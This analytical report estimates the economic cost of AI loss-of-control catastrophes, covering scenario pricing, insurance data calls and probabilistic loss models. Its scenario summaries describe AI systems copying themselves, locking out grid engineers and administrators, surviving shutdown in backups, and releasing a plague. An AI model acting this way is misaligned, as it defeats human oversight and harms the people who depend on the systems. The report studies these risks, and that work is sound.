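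The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a scale from 0 to 5 based mostly on where warning signs appear, rather than on monetary damage. Level 1 means that signs appear only in research or controlled tests, level 3 means that there are consistent patterns across several real deployments, and level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work. The scale is useful for monitoring, since a failure can be alarming before it is expensive, but it can't help estimate the size of the damage.

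### How twelve stories got a price

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome, either as a story or as a step-by-step argument. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and 12 of the 40 had outcomes specific enough to price. For six they found an existing estimate for a similar event, and for the other six they made their own rough calculation.

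| Scenario | Comparison | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and robs banks | The "billions of dollars" in the story | $3 billion | $2 to $5 billion |
| An email assistant makes people anxious | Medical costs of anxiety in the United States | $6.32 billion a year | none given |
| AI systems black out power grids | Value of undelivered electricity | $2.26 trillion | $0.82 to $3.69 trillion |
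| A military AI system starts a US-China conflict | Two studies of a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | $1 to $10 trillion |
| A security program locks out its operators | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria | $13.3 trillion | $1.28 to $25.4 trillion |
| An AI system helps terrorists release a plague | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | $13.8 to $15 trillion |
| People shut down an economy run by AI | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | none given |
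| An AI system releases a deadlier plague itself | Death rates like those of the Black Death | $120 trillion | $100 to $140 trillion |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | A value per life, and the world's wealth | $543.5 trillion | $487 to $600 trillion |

The lowest estimate, $3 billion, is less than half of the roughly $6.3 billion that hackers stole from Binance in October 2026, according to The Record. The estimate includes only the money stolen in the story, although the AI system uses that money to bribe people and ruins anyone who tries to stop it.

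The anxiety estimate is just as narrow. It assumes that the email assistant gives an anxiety disorder to one more American adult in every hundred, or 2.74 million people, and that each of them needs $2,305 of extra medical care a year. It leaves out lost work, other countries and the anxiety itself. If a year with the disorder is worth a tenth less than a healthy year, and a year of life is worth $611,000, the value the US health department uses, the loss would be $167 billion a year. A scenario that seemed 158 times too small to reach a trillion dollars would then pass that mark in six years. Both the tenth and the one in a hundred are guesses.

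### The blackout sum

The blackout scenario, from a 2025 essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, illustrates the method best because all the steps are visible. In the scenario, power companies let AI systems balance supply and demand, but the systems turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. They cut off customers for longer and longer, and eventually block the engineers who try to intervene.

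Stix and colleagues assume that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. They multiply the missing electricity by the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour (MWh) they don't receive. An average American home uses a little less than one megawatt-hour a month.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
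| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Missing in the EU | 33.8 million MWh | 101.25 million MWh |
| Missing in the United States | 48.24 million MWh | 144.72 million MWh |
| Missing in total | 82.04 million MWh | 245.97 million MWh |
| Value of each MWh | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Loss | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The low case is 82.04 million × $10,000 = $820 billion, or $0.82 trillion. (The paper misprints this as $0.82 billion but uses the correct figure afterwards.) The average of the two cases is $2.26 trillion.

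The story gives no exact duration for the blackouts, so three months is an assumption, and the estimated loss is roughly proportional to that duration. If the blackouts lasted one month, the average loss would be $0.75 trillion, below the threshold. The loss reaches $1 trillion after 25 days in the high case and after 111 days in the low case. Leaving out the EU lowers the average to $1.33 trillion.

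The value per megawatt-hour is harder to judge. Stix and colleagues took it from a study of the main Texas grid, using the figure for an outage of 8 to 16 hours. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, a kilowatt-hour is worth $10, while an American household pays around 20 cents for it. That is plausible for a sudden outage, when food spoils and factories stop halfway through a job. But it can't hold for all electricity, because three months of American and European demand would then be worth $16 trillion, more than the roughly $12.5 trillion the two economies produce in that time.

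In a long shortage, people would adapt in ways that lower the loss per megawatt-hour. They would buy generators and move work to hours when the power was on, and grid operators would supply hospitals and factories first. But in this scenario the AI systems have locked the operators out, so nobody may be able to decide who gets power first, and a water supply that survives one night without electricity may not survive a month. An estimate near one trillion dollars seems about right, and it agrees fairly well with the Lloyd's study of an attack on the American grid, whose most extreme scenario also cost about a trillion. It is hard to say whether losses from the blackouts would exceed the trillion-dollar threshold.

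### Two hurricanes and a depression

Kalra and Boudreaux also wrote the scenario behind the $13.3 trillion estimate. In it, American organisations adopt an AI program that prevents cyberattacks, and by 2028 the program treats human delay as a danger. It revokes administrators' access, and hospitals, ports and banks slow drastically. When people take systems offline, copies of the program survive in the backups.

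Stix and colleagues compare this to a hurricane that hits every part of the United States at once. For their low estimate, they take the damage from Hurricane Sandy, which struck 22 million people in New York and New Jersey in 2012, and scale it up to the whole US population. For their high estimate, they do the same with Hurricane Maria, which devastated Puerto Rico in 2017. The estimates are $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, or about $3,800 and $75,000 per American.

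The two hurricanes were chosen because both closed ports and disrupted services, as the security program does. But much of a hurricane's cost comes from wrecked houses, roads and power lines, which a program that revokes passwords doesn't damage. Scaling the losses up to the whole country also treats inland states such as Kansas as if they had coastlines. There is one good reason to think the method underestimates the cost, because after Sandy the rest of the country could send repair crews and money, and nobody could do that if every state were in trouble.

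A simpler check is to compare the published estimate with lost output. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so to lose $13.3 trillion it would have to produce nothing for more than five months. If the program stopped a quarter of American output for three months, which would already be extraordinary, the loss would be $1.9 trillion. That is still over the threshold, but only a seventh of the published estimate and much closer to the Sandy figure than to the Maria one.

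The estimate of $16.7 trillion for economic dislocation is probably much too low. It applies the fall in world output between 1929 and 1932, about 15%, to the $111.3 trillion that the world produced in 2025, so it counts only one year of lost output. In the scenario, from a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, automated companies trade with each other in a "production web" that nobody can steer any longer. In the best case people manage to shut it down, and "decades" of deprivation still follow.

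That is the loss in a single year at the bottom of the slump. If output were 5% lower in the first year, 10% in the second and 15% in the third, the three years together would cost $33 trillion. If it then stayed 15% lower for 20 years, the loss would be a further $334 trillion, even without counting expected economic growth. Stix and colleagues call their figure extremely conservative. The table compares this one-year loss with losses that cover several years, so the order of the scenarios partly reflects how long each comparison runs.

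### What an AI-triggered war would cost

In the war scenario, a military AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam communications. China responds, both sides let AI systems direct their forces, and skirmishes become common. Trade routes are disrupted and diplomacy fails. Nobody wanted a war, and the first error seems to be an accident rather than misalignment.

Stix and colleagues average two estimates of the cost of a US-China conflict over Taiwan. They put the 2022 estimate, from the research firm Rhodium, at 1% of world output, or $1 trillion. The other, from Bloomberg Economics, is 10%, or $10 trillion, and appeared in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* in January 2024. The $1 trillion figure may not match what Rhodium published. AllMind's *Taiwan conflict ‘catastrophic’ for China*, a news summary, attributes a range of $2 to $3 trillion to Rhodium, though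 it may refer to a later figure.

A newer version of the upper estimate, from Bloomberg Economics (2026), puts the cost of a war at $10.6 trillion, or about 9.6% of world output, in the first year alone. The damage is so large mainly because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. According to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*, the study projects that Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, China's by 11% and the US economy by 6.6% (about $2 trillion). If the global loss were spread evenly over the year, it would reach $1 trillion in 34 days.

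But the story never mentions Taiwan. Skirmishes in Southeast Asia would disrupt shipping, but they might leave the chip factories running. Bloomberg's 2024 model also put the cost of a blockade of Taiwan without a war at $5 trillion, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). A blockade is closer to the events in the story than a full war or a 1% dip, so $5.5 trillion may be a reasonable estimate, though being halfway between the other two estimates doesn't justify it.

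Both estimates behind it exclude the direct costs of fighting. AllMind also cites a German Marshall Fund model of a major war, with Chinese losses of roughly 100,000 troops and about 100,000 Taiwanese casualties, half of them civilians. If half of these 200,000 people died and each death were valued at $10 million, the deaths alone would amount to $1 trillion.

A war like this would be a trillion-dollar catastrophe, but people would argue for decades about whether AI had caused it, because the drones could not have started it unless two hostile powers had their forces close together.

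### Pricing extinction

In four of the twelve stories everyone dies, and all four get the same price, the average of two calculations. One comes from the American judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000 and human extinction at $600 trillion in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) describes the book as being about risks that could at worst end civilisation or all life on earth. The other calculation uses the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would be lost.

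Dividing $600 trillion by $50,000 gives 12 billion people, but only about 8 billion are alive. Posner may have been counting a future population, as he did in another calculation that Afflictor reproduces from a magazine article. That calculation came to $336 million billion, or 560 times as much. If he also assumed 12 billion people there, he valued each life at $28 million.

Averaging is an odd way to combine the two methods, since Posner's sum counts only lives and the wealth figure counts only property. Anyone who thinks both matter should add them, which gives $1,087 trillion.

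| Method | Price of extinction |
|---|---|
| 8 billion lives at $50,000 | $400 trillion |
| The world's wealth | $487 trillion |
| 12 billion lives at $50,000 (Posner) | $600 trillion |
| All expected world output for five years, 2027 to 2031 | $725 trillion |
| 8 billion lives at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million | $114,000 trillion |
| Posner's other calculation | $336,000 trillion |

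The first four results are close together, which makes the price look more reliable than it is. They agree because the chosen value of a life is very low and because the world's wealth happens to be about four years of its output. The low value also leads to absurd comparisons. Reason reported a talk in which Posner priced a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, using $7 million a life and adding $300 trillion for pain and suffering. By his own figures, that plague would cost more than human extinction, which he priced at $600 trillion. A hostile review in Mises Daily called the $600 trillion figure an "unintentional reductio ad absurdum" of this kind of economics.

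The same thing happens within the list of twelve, where the estimates for the two plagues differ in what they count as well as in how many people die. The deadlier plague kills between 25% and 35% of humanity and costs $120 trillion at $50,000 a life. At a worldwide average of $2 million a life, it would cost $4,800 trillion, almost nine times the listed cost of extinction. The estimate for the milder plague is based on the output lost to COVID-19 and leaves out nearly all the value of the deaths.

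Some critics think that any such price misses what is bad about extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that Posner's approach leaves out the generations who would never be born. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) makes the related point that economic models describe shocks after which output recovers and people rebuild, which can't happen after extinction. Both objections are convincing, but they don't affect the count of scenarios above a trillion dollars, because even the lowest price in the table is 400 times that.

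### What the averages hide

Most of the estimates are midpoints between a low guess and a high one. The midpoint for the security program, $13.3 trillion, is ten times the low guess of $1.28 trillion but only about half the high guess of $25.4 trillion. When guesses differ by a large factor, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) treats them more evenly. It gives $5.7 trillion for the security program, $3.2 trillion for the war and $1.7 trillion for the blackouts. All three are still above the threshold, but changing the averaging method alone cuts the estimate for the security program by more than half.

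The study's chart also has error bars, which Stix and colleagues describe as 50% confidence intervals. With only two estimates, their formula gives an interval that runs exactly from one estimate to the other, so the bar adds no information. It would be a true 50% interval if the estimates were independent measurements of the same quantity, with errors that followed a bell curve. But the two war estimates come from studies of different Taiwan conflicts, so they don't measure the same quantity. For the war, the same formula gives a 95% interval of minus $52 trillion to plus $63 trillion.

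The bar for the COVID-like plague is misleadingly short. Its two figures, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion, are both estimates of what COVID-19 cost. They are close enough to show that economists roughly agree about that pandemic, but they don't indicate how closely an AI-assisted plague would resemble it. Taken literally, the bar implies even odds that such a plague would cost an amount between those two figures, which is implausible.

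### The stories that never got a price

The twelve scenarios are a small, unrepresentative sample. They come from only eight works, and half come from just two, by Kalra and Boudreaux and by Critch and Russell. The other 28 loss-of-control scenarios were left out because their outcomes were too vague to price or too uncertain for a single figure to mean much. Extinction makes up a third of the list because it is vivid and its damage is easy to calculate, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. A slow, passive loss of control has no date, death toll or obvious precedent, so it is probably missing even if it is the more likely cause of trillion-dollar damage.

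This makes it risky to draw conclusions from the list as a whole. Stix and colleagues note that no scenario costs less than the $1.4 billion threshold, and infer that researchers don't mean small failures when they talk about loss of control. Another explanation is that people rarely write detailed scenarios about minor nuisances. Ten of the twelve scenarios cost more than a trillion dollars, but that share also reflects what authors find worth imagining. The chance that a real loss of control would cost that much could be far lower.

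Stix and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities, so we can't judge from the prices alone which scenario deserves the most worry. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the blackouts had a 1% chance of happening in a given year and extinction had a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected loss would be $22.6 billion a year from the blackouts and $5.4 billion from extinction, even though the price of extinction is 240 times as high. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000 instead, its expected loss would be $54 billion a year, more than twice that of the blackouts.

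## Estimating losses by war game and underwriting

Insurers usually estimate future losses from past claims. This works for house fires because thousands of similar houses burn every year. The American Academy of Actuaries gives three reasons it works badly for terrorism: attacks are rare, their costs vary enormously, and terrorists don't choose targets at random but pick those where they can do the most damage. Deliberate attacks with AI raise the same problems, and large AI accidents would be just as rare and variable.

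Every year the US Treasury invents a terrorist attack, specifies the hour and place, and requires insurers to calculate what they would owe if it happened. This partly makes up for the lack of history. Unlike Stix and colleagues, who relied on historical comparisons, these insurers can look up which of their customers the attack would hit.

### How the data call works

The exercise is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002 after insurers stopped covering terrorism. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the rules set out in the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before. Above that, if the industry's losses exceed $200 million, the government pays 80%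 and the insurer 20%. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has paid its deductible owes anything more.

To see how the programme would cope with an attack, the Treasury runs a yearly "data call", which has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. The part about the imagined attack has five steps:

1. The Treasury writes one scenario and publishes it with a reporting form. It fixes details such as the size of the explosion and the share of workers killed, so that every insurer prices the same event.
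2. Each insurer identifies the policies that the attack would affect and estimates what it would owe. Many use commercial terrorism models for this.
3. The insurer divides the loss between its customers' deductibles, itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.
4. A private statistical firm collects the forms and combines the answers so that the Treasury can't identify individual insurers.
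5. The Treasury publishes totals for large American insurers, for certain foreign insurers, and for "captives", which companies set up to insure themselves.

Small insurers skip the scenario. The large American insurers that answered the 2026 call earned at least 99.7% of all large American insurers' premiums. A voluntary survey would probably have a lower response rate.

### The attack on Virginia's data centres

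In the 2026 scenario, from the US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists seize a large cargo jet leaving Dulles airport on a Tuesday morning in June 2025. They blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The explosion damages everything within 500 metres, including eleven data centres and an electricity substation. Insurers must assume that property damage falls from 100% near the centre to 25% at the edge, and that 40% of the insured workers in the zone die.

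At the same time, the terrorists use malware they planted earlier to shut down a large cloud provider nationwide. The provider restores a quarter of its services after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, another after 72 and the last after 168. The average service is down for (18 + 36 + 72 + 168) ÷ 4 = 73.5 hours, or about three days. Insurers count the profits their customers lose in that time, but not ransoms, lawsuits or fines.

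Insured losses across the three groups total about $14.6 billion. The cloud outage accounts for about $12.9 billion of this, and property damage and worker injuries together account for about $1.6 billion. (In the Treasury's tables, the parts add up to slightly less than the total.) The government would pay about $4.8 billion and later recover 140% of that through surcharges on commercial insurance.

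The 2026 scenario is the costliest of the last four. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the US Treasury's previous report on the programme.

| Data call | Imagined attack | Insured loss | How many times larger a trillion dollars is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | 231 |
| 2024 | Radioactive car bomb in Atlanta | $10.1 billion | 99 |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | 659 |
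| 2026 | Data centres and a cloud provider | $14.6 billion | 69 |

These are only insured losses, so the total damage would be much larger. According to Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026), construction at a single data-centre location can cost $20 billion before any technology goes in. Either the eleven buildings in Ashburn cost far less than that, or much of their value isn't insured against terrorism with the companies that answered, but the pooled results don't show which.

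Each insurer is instructed to choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it most, which can raise the total. If insurers choose different providers, the total combines losses from more than one outage, although only one happens in the scenario. The $12.9 billion is therefore an upper limit on what these insurers expect to pay for any single provider's outage of this length.

Like Stix and colleagues, the Treasury puts a price on the disaster but no probability.

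### How high the modelled losses go

The highest figure that Carpenter and colleagues mention from the programme is more than $240 billion, for an attack on nuclear power plants. The US Treasury calculated it in 2024 with a commercial model, not from insurers' answers, and for a single plant, Indian Point near New York, which had already closed. In the scenario, armed attackers disable the safety systems, and the wind carries radioactive material 50 miles south over heavily populated areas. The damage to other people's property comes to $240.8 billion, and workers' compensation adds $5.1 billion.

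The Treasury also modelled an airliner crashing into a reactor at the same plant. In that scenario the safety systems survived, and the property loss was $3.9 billion, 62 times less. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether the safety systems fail, and knowing local property values doesn't help to judge that. Still, $240 billion is not an absurd figure. Cleanup and compensation after the Fukushima accident had cost an estimated $191 billion by January 2017. The worst cases in government studies of reactor accidents from 1957 and 1975 were about a third as high as the Treasury's, after adjustment for inflation.

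Other models give higher estimates. The American Academy of Actuaries (2006) estimated that a large chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological attack could cause insured losses of up to $778 billion in New York, but $42.2 billion in a city the size of Des Moines. American consumer prices have risen by about 60% since 2006, so the New York figure would be around $1.2 trillion in today's money, without counting any growth in the city. Insurance modellers were therefore estimating losses of roughly this size long before anyone asked them to do so for AI.

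### The proposal for AI

In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the US government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Government experts would write the scenarios, and insurers would have to estimate the losses. The terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, excluding the insurers' work. The Treasury estimates that the full form takes a large insurer about 90 hours. If 700 insurers each spent that long, at $150 an hour, their work would add about $9 million. The exercise would still be cheap compared with the value of even a small improvement in preparing for a trillion-dollar loss.

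Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to be useful even if the loss estimate is poor, because writing a detailed scenario can reveal a weakness that somebody can fix now. Insurers would also bring actuaries and models that the organisers of ordinary war games lack, and both sides would get better at the exercise by repeating it. Only 57 underwriting firms took part in Lloyd's own disaster scenarios in 2023, whereas the Treasury can compel hundreds to answer.

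The main objection is that AI disasters may be too large or too new for this method. The attacks the Treasury considers happen in one place and end within days, while an AI disaster might spread around the world and trigger others. Carpenter and colleagues accept the concern but reply that insurers already know how to price many of the resulting losses. A hospital that loses its records for a week loses about the same amount whether or not the attacker used AI. This reply is convincing for cyberattacks and pandemics, but much less convincing for a scenario in which companies run by AI systems slowly take over an economy, because no insurer has a policy for anything similar.

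They also point out that in 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable, and now there is a thriving market. But that market has a government backstop, and the programme doesn't require anyone to pay for losses above $100 billion. In a trillion-dollar catastrophe, nine tenths of the damage would be above that limit. Insurers are supposed to estimate losses well because their own money is at stake, but above the limit it isn't, so they have little commercial reason to estimate that part accurately.

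An AI exercise would probably need its own legal basis as well. Under the terrorism law, an attack counts only if people commit it to coerce the public or influence the government. This would exclude a faulty update, a theft for money, and an AI system that acts on its own. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the programme's framework was not designed for cyber risk either, and recommended a separate federal reinsurance programme.

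Finally, frightening scenarios might make people overreact to AI. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would reduce this overreaction, because insurers would give little weight to implausible scenarios. That would require the organisers to ask insurers for probabilities, which the terrorism data call doesn't do.

### A model of imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) had already expressed the idea mathematically, with probabilities. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. People can price an event only once they have imagined it, so the aim of writing scenarios is to shrink the third group.

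One team writes a story as a chain of events, such as a terrorist using an AI model to design a nerve agent and then releasing it in the New York subway. The story is most useful if it includes a step where a different decision would have prevented the loss. A separate group of underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. Keeping the groups apart lets the underwriters be sceptical of a story that its writers may find convincing. An agency adds the underwriters' estimate to a running total, publishes it and asks for the next story.

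The model assumes that events of each kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year. Each event causes a loss Z, which varies according to a probability distribution with an average of ξ. If N events happen in t years, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Insurers call this a compound Poisson process. (The full model also has small, continuous gains and losses, which the scenario exercise ignores.) The expected loss per year is simply λ × ξ, and the expected losses from different kinds of event can be added together. With invented numbers:

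| Imagined event | Chance per year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid blackout | 0.5% | $800 billion | $4 billion |
| Payments outage | 0.2% | $2 trillion | $4 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Total | | | $18 billion |

*Dark Speculation* compares this total with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and notices each imagined risk with only probability π. The first result is that such an analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ for each kind of event. If π is 30%, the analyst's estimate would average $5.4 billion, which is $12.6 billion too low.

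The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. For each kind of event, the missing variance is (1 − π) × λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of the loss from one event. Because ξ is squared, overlooking a rare but enormous disaster distorts the variance estimate most. The paper also finds that scenarios add most in the early rounds, and add less if the analyst would have learned about the risks anyway. It proves that the best time to stop is when another scenario would cost more than it is worth, though that time may never come if new risks keep appearing.

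### What the proof assumes

The proof shows less than it seems to because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. The expected losses are all positive, so leaving some out always gives a smaller total. If the true expected loss were $6 billion a year, the analyst's $5.4 billion would be nearly right and the underwriters' $18 billion would be three times the true figure.

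*Dark Speculation* lets the underwriters make mistakes, but its main version assumes that their errors average out to zero. There is some reason to doubt this, since the forecasts for Hong and colleagues' biology trial, for example, were too high for both groups. *Dark Speculation* separately considers errors that don't average out. It finds that sceptical underwriters can correct an alarming story if they become more accurate as the imagined disaster gets larger, but it offers no evidence that real underwriters do.

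Adding up scenarios also requires that they don't overlap. Ten writers could describe ten versions of the same attack on a payments system. If each version were assigned the attack's full 0.2% yearly chance, the total would overstate the risk as 2%. Underwriters would have to divide the 0.2% among the ten versions.

The model also assumes that one disaster doesn't make another more likely. In practice, several attacks may follow the discovery of one software flaw, and a blackout can cause a banking crisis. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges this limitation and argues that a more complicated model could include such links. It also raises the possibility that a misaligned AI system might choose whatever harmful action people had not imagined. That would be a reason to keep some scenarios secret, though secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

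### Why the shape of the distribution matters

The exceedance probability is the chance that losses in a given period exceed a stated amount. If every event in the invented table cost exactly its average, only the payments outage and the pandemic would exceed a trillion dollars, and the yearly exceedance probability would be about 0.3%. But a blackout that costs $800 billion on average will sometimes cost more than a trillion, and an underwriter needs the whole distribution of losses to know how often.

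The simplest distribution in *Dark Speculation* is the exponential. If losses average m, the chance that an event costs more than x is

P(loss > x) = e^(−x/m)

With an average loss of $10 billion, the chance that an event causes more than a trillion dollars in losses is e^(−100), or about 1 in 10⁴³. Even if an event happened every second for the age of the universe, a loss that large would almost certainly never occur.

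Under a Pareto distribution, large losses become rare much more slowly:

P(loss > x) = (smallest loss ÷ x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly the chance of a loss falls as the loss gets larger, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. If the smallest loss is $1 billion and α is 1, a loss ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely.

| Loss from one event | Exponential, average $10 billion | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 1 |
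|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | 37% | 3.2% | 10% |
| Over $100 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Over $1 trillion | 1 in 10⁴³ | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5 has an average loss of only $3 billion, less than a third of the exponential's. But a trillion-dollar loss is possible in practice only under the Pareto, so comparing averages would wrongly suggest that it is the safer of the two. If two events of at least $1 billion happened every year, a trillion-dollar loss would occur on average once every 16,000 years with an exponent of 1.5, and once every 500 years with an exponent of 1.

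It is hard to tell from past losses which exponent is right. Suppose an insurer has records of 50 events, and none cost more than $100 billion. The chance of such a record is 95% if the exponent is 1.5 and 61% if it is 1. Both exponents fit the data, but a trillion-dollar loss is 32 times as likely if the exponent is 1.

The average loss can also stop being useful, because it can depend heavily on the largest disaster the underwriter is willing to consider. With an exponent of 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add $2.3 billion to the average, and so does each tenfold range above that, such as $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Without a cap on losses, the average is therefore infinite. It is $6.9 billion with a cap of $1 trillion, and $13.1 billion with a cap of $500 trillion, which is roughly the world's wealth.

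The proofs in *Dark Speculation* use the moment-generating function, which doesn't exist for Pareto losses. They therefore don't cover such extreme losses, though the paper cites other research that does. The result about expected losses still holds for Pareto exponents above 1, because the average is finite. The result about variance fails for exponents of 2 or less, because the variance is infinite.

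### What is known about real tails

Large disasters seem to account for much of the total damage, as a heavy tail would imply. The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. According to the US Treasury, insurers other than captives earned about $64.1 billion from terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, so a loss the size of September 11 would have used up nearly all of that 23-year income. The costs of epidemics vary even more. COVID-19 cost the world economy over 300 times as much as SARS.

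There is less evidence about cyberattacks. A 2023 review that *Dark Speculation* cites found that few papers had measured how the severity of cyber losses is distributed. The US Treasury therefore used a commercial model to simulate attacks on insurers' portfolios 10,000 times. The results include losses for different return periods. A 1-in-1,000-year loss has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in any year.

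| Imagined cyberattack | Insurers | More frequent loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware through an email provider | 23 small | $51.6 million (1 in 20 years) | $1.7 billion | 1.1 |
| Cancelling the certificates that websites use to prove their identity | 13 large | $1.6 billion (1 in 50 years) | $13.9 billion | 1.4 |
| Ransomware that spreads through an operating system | 61 of both kinds | $3.29 billion (1 in 100 years) | $49.2 billion | 0.85 |

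The last column, which is not from the Treasury, shows the exponent a Pareto distribution would need to pass through both points. For the operating-system attack, a loss ten times as rare is 15 times as large, so the exponent is log 10 ÷ log 15, or about 0.85.

These exponents suggest heavy tails, but they are weak evidence. They come from a model's assumptions rather than actual claims, and each is calculated from only two points. The exponent of 0.85 is probably too low because the model shows no loss from this attack at 1 in 50 years, which puts the 1-in-100-year loss close to where losses begin. Insured losses also can't exceed the policies' combined limits, which total $1.84 trillion across the 61 insurers. A trillion-dollar payout would use up more than half of that.

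Total damage can reach a trillion dollars even when insured damage is far smaller. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 caused an estimated $4 billion of economic losses, of which insurers paid about $60 million, or 1.5%. If insurers paid the same share of losses from the 1-in-1,000-year attack on an operating system, the total loss would be about $3.3 trillion. More firms have cyber insurance now, so the insured share should be higher, but even at 5% the total would be $984 billion.

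## Step-by-step probability models and expert forecasts

There has never been a trillion-dollar AI catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate the probability of one by counting past cases. They instead split a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask experts and forecasters for an overall probability. Both approaches have produced many estimates, but few concern losses near a trillion dollars.

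### Six steps from a gang to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to build such an estimate in six steps. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They apply the method to cyberattacks in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). One of its cases is ransomware against small companies:

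1. Choose scenarios. Different attackers, targets and methods combine into hundreds of possible scenarios, and Murray and colleagues kept nine. In this one, gangs of about ten people break into small companies through a flaw in a public website, copy the data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.
2. Break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate. Here these are the number of gangs, the attacks each gang makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is a product of smaller steps, such as getting in and disabling the backups.
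3. Set a baseline without AI, using past cases, police records and security companies' surveys.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Estimate what AI adds. Experts imagine an AI system that can reliably do tasks up to a certain difficulty, and judge how it would change each part. They give a best guess, a low value, a high value and their confidence that the truth lies in between. Then they discuss their answers and revise them.
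6. Combine the estimates and carry the uncertainty through. A computer picks a value for each part at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The result is a range of losses instead of a single figure.

The baseline for the ransomware case is a simple product:

10 gangs × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked this by asking whether the gangs' income would be believable. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which seems reasonable. They also tested one of their expert reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring about large mistakes in the baseline, which can be compared with past cases, but less so about step 5, which has no past cases.

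### What the nine scenarios showed

The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The estimates took so much work that the experts covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the estimates of five different experts.

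AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It seemed to reduce the loss in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this is probably an artefact. Although the simulated experts argued that AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker, they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

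Claude also estimated the ransomware case, so its answers can be compared with the human ones. They were close for probabilities, but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total losses, in places more than ten times as large. These are the results from the simulated experts:

| AI available to the gangs | Most likely yearly loss | High estimate (95th percentile) | How many times larger a trillion dollars is than the high estimate |
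|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of late 2025 | $103 million | $1.7 billion | 572 |
| A model that can do all the benchmark tasks | $196 million | $2.9 billion | 344 |

The $102 million baseline and the $103 million in the table aren't directly comparable, because the baseline multiplies best guesses, while the table gives the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that the AI of 2025 made no difference. The table's second row is probably the better guide now, since models that break into hardened test networks are well beyond those of late 2025. Even if the human experts were right and the high estimate should be ten times as large, it would be $29 billion, about 3% of a trillion dollars.

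### Could the method reach a trillion?

The ransomware total is the sum of about 128 successful attacks a year, each costing around $0.8 million. It would take 1.25 million such attacks to reach a trillion dollars, and they would not count as a catastrophe in the sense used here unless something connected them.

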